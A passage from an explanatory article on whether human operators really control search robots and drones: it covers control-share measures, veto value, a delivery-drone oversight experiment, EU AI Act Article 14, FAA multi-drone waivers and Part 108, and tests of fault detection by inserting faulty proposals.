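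A high share does not prove good control, since an operator who decided by tossing a coin would score 100%. The measure also assumes that people and machines behave the same way throughout, which rules out learning and fatigue. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) calls the analysis an initial step towards real systems. The measure is more useful as a warning that an operator had little influence on an outcome. If her share is close to zero, an employer or a court should hesitate to blame her.

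### The rarely used veto

A veto can be valuable even when the operator's average share of control is small. At the rate in the opening example, two proposals in 1,000 are wrong. An operator who stops one of them halves the number of wrong entries, although she rejects only one proposal in 1,000. If that entry would have led the robot under a falling roof, her one refusal may be worth more than all her approvals.

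The formula works badly in such cases. If one counts only the robot's proposals to enter, the robot always recommends the same thing, so all the variation comes from the operator and her share is 100%. If one also counts an equal number of stretches that the robot leaves out by itself, her share drops to 0.6%, even though she has done the same work.

Nor can the average share be applied to a single accident. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, point out that one event gives no distribution from which to calculate entropy. They add other measures, one of which rates how reasonable the person's choice was, given what she could know at the time:

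Reasonableness = e^(U(chosen action) − U(best action))

U is the expected benefit. This score suits an inquiry into one fatal approval better than an average does, but the units of U are arbitrary. A choice one unit worse than the best scores 37%, and one two units worse scores 14%, so the scale the investigators choose affects the verdict.

A rarely used veto gives the operator control only if she notices the wrong proposal, and the experiments on complacency suggest that she is less likely to notice it when wrong proposals are rare. Checking also takes time and leads to wrong refusals. If she spends five seconds on each proposal, 1,000 of them take 83 minutes. If one of those is a bad entry and she wrongly refuses 1% of the others, she turns down about ten good proposals for the one bad entry she stops. This is worthwhile if the bad entry would have lost the robot, but not if it would have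 lost only ten minutes.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) put 274 online participants in nearly this position, overseeing a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. In each, the screen listed six actions, and software had blocked none, two, four or five of them. Participants had seven seconds to pick one of the remaining actions or reject them all. The right action was available in every situation except the last, in which every action led to a crash.

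People left with one action made the best decisions and felt least responsible for the crash. Those left with two felt as responsible as those left with six but decided no better, so the software improved the results only when it left people no choice.

Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions (the paper gives both 50 and 44 out of 2,800). Faas and colleagues think this was because rejecting them could not save the drone. Refusing is useful only if it leads to a safer course, which it does when a ground robot stops and waits but not when a drone's battery is empty.

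### European and American rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it, and stop it. The article doesn't specify how many errors they must catch or how quickly. Faas and colleagues cite the argument that a choice that can't change anything should not satisfy the Act.

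The Act has no category for search robots. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that dispatches emergency services or sets priorities for them, so software that ranks places for rescuers to visit might qualify. A robot that only explores and sends pictures probably wouldn't, though AI can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a machine. Drones come mainly under EU aviation law, where Article 14 doesn't apply directly, and the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

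The duties are not in force yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

In the United States, the standard rules for small drones let a pilot in command fly only one aircraft at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. According to *The BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article by the drone manufacturer Skydio, Las Vegas police received approval in September 2025 for one pilot to oversee up to four Skydio drones. The New York Power Authority followed in January 2026. The FAA has since created a quicker procedure for public safety organizations, and another 12 agencies have waivers.

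One pilot can supervise four drones without running four searches at once. In Skydio's examples, one drone flies itself home while the pilot works with the next, or all four follow programmed inspection routes. Under the simple fan-out formula, a pilot can manage four drones if each can work alone for three times as long as the pilot takes to help it. If the pilot spends ten minutes looking for a missing child through one camera, the other three drones would need to work alone for half an hour.

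A new rule, Part 108, is meant to make flights beyond the pilot's sight routine. It would replace case-by-case exemptions, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026). When the FAA reopened the consultation in January, it asked for views on right of way and collision avoidance, but not on how many drones one person can supervise. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives 7 December 2026 as the deadline for the final version.

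### Testing whether the operator has control

A waiver or an approval button gives an operator formal authority, but it does not show whether she can catch a robot's mistakes. A design team can test this by inserting faulty proposals into a rehearsal, such as one to enter a flooded gallery, and counting how many she refuses. The 1993 experiment on engine gauges used this method, as does airport security when it adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

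If operators detect about 80% of faults, a test with 100 faults measures that rate to within about 8 percentage points, and one with 20 faults to within 18. At the natural rate of one fault in 500 proposals, 100 faults would take almost 1,700 hours. The team therefore has to insert faults more often, but operators then come to expect them and catch more than they would in a real mission. The first fault each operator meets is the most realistic, so the team should report it separately. If 10 of 20 operators miss their first fault, the true miss rate probably lies between 27% and 73%. That range is wide, but even its low end is too high for a reliable safeguard.

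The next thing to measure is whether the operator has enough time. Suppose the robot acts unless she objects within 20 seconds, and she needs 15 seconds on average to understand a proposal, with a standard deviation of 6. She will understand it in time in 80% of cases. If she needs ten seconds more because she is attending to another robot, that falls to 20%.

Logs can show how long a detection waits for the operator and how long the operator then takes to decide. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* records that in Mission 5 of the CSIRO trial, a robot flagged a rope at 2:54. The operator opened the detection at 7:42 and had scored it by 8:08. The wait lasted almost five minutes and the decision took 26 seconds, so a clearer picture would have saved little time. In the same mission, by contrast, the operator opened the survivor detection after 24 seconds but needed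 more than five minutes to score it.

Judging an operator's refusals requires both the share of wrong proposals that she refuses and the share of her refusals that are justified. Five refusals in 1,000 proposals are excellent if only five proposals were wrong and she caught them all, but alarming if 50 were wrong. A target for the number of refusals would only encourage operators to refuse good proposals. There seem to be no published figures for either ratio for search robots. The drone experiment comes closest, but it can't provide one because the refusals in it were useless.

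Manual control needs a separate test. After an hour of smooth automatic work, the team can hand a robot over to the operator without warning, record how long she takes to get it moving safely, and compare that with her time when she has been driving all along. If the gap grows from month to month, she needs more practice. The pooled experiments support testing this, since manual performance after a failure tended to be worse with more automation, but they did not examine whether practice closes the gap. The best evidence on training concerns a related skill. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey found in 2008 that people who had seen an automated aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards.

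To separate needed from unneeded interventions, a log has to contain more than the operator's commands. For each decision it should record:

- what the robot proposed and how confident the software was
- what was on the operator's screen, and for how long
- what she did
- what the robot would have done next, from a replay of its sensor data
- what later turned out to be true, for example that the gallery was flooded

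An independent reviewer can then label each intervention as needed, unneeded or impossible to judge, and should check the approvals in the same way.

The team can also use such a log to estimate what would have happened if every proposal had been approved automatically, and compare that with the outcomes of the operator's decisions. If one proposal in 500 is wrong, collecting ten wrong ones takes about 170 hours of recordings. If the operator stopped eight of the ten and refused few good proposals, her authority changed the search. If she stopped only one, the team should give her fewer proposals to approve and more time for each.
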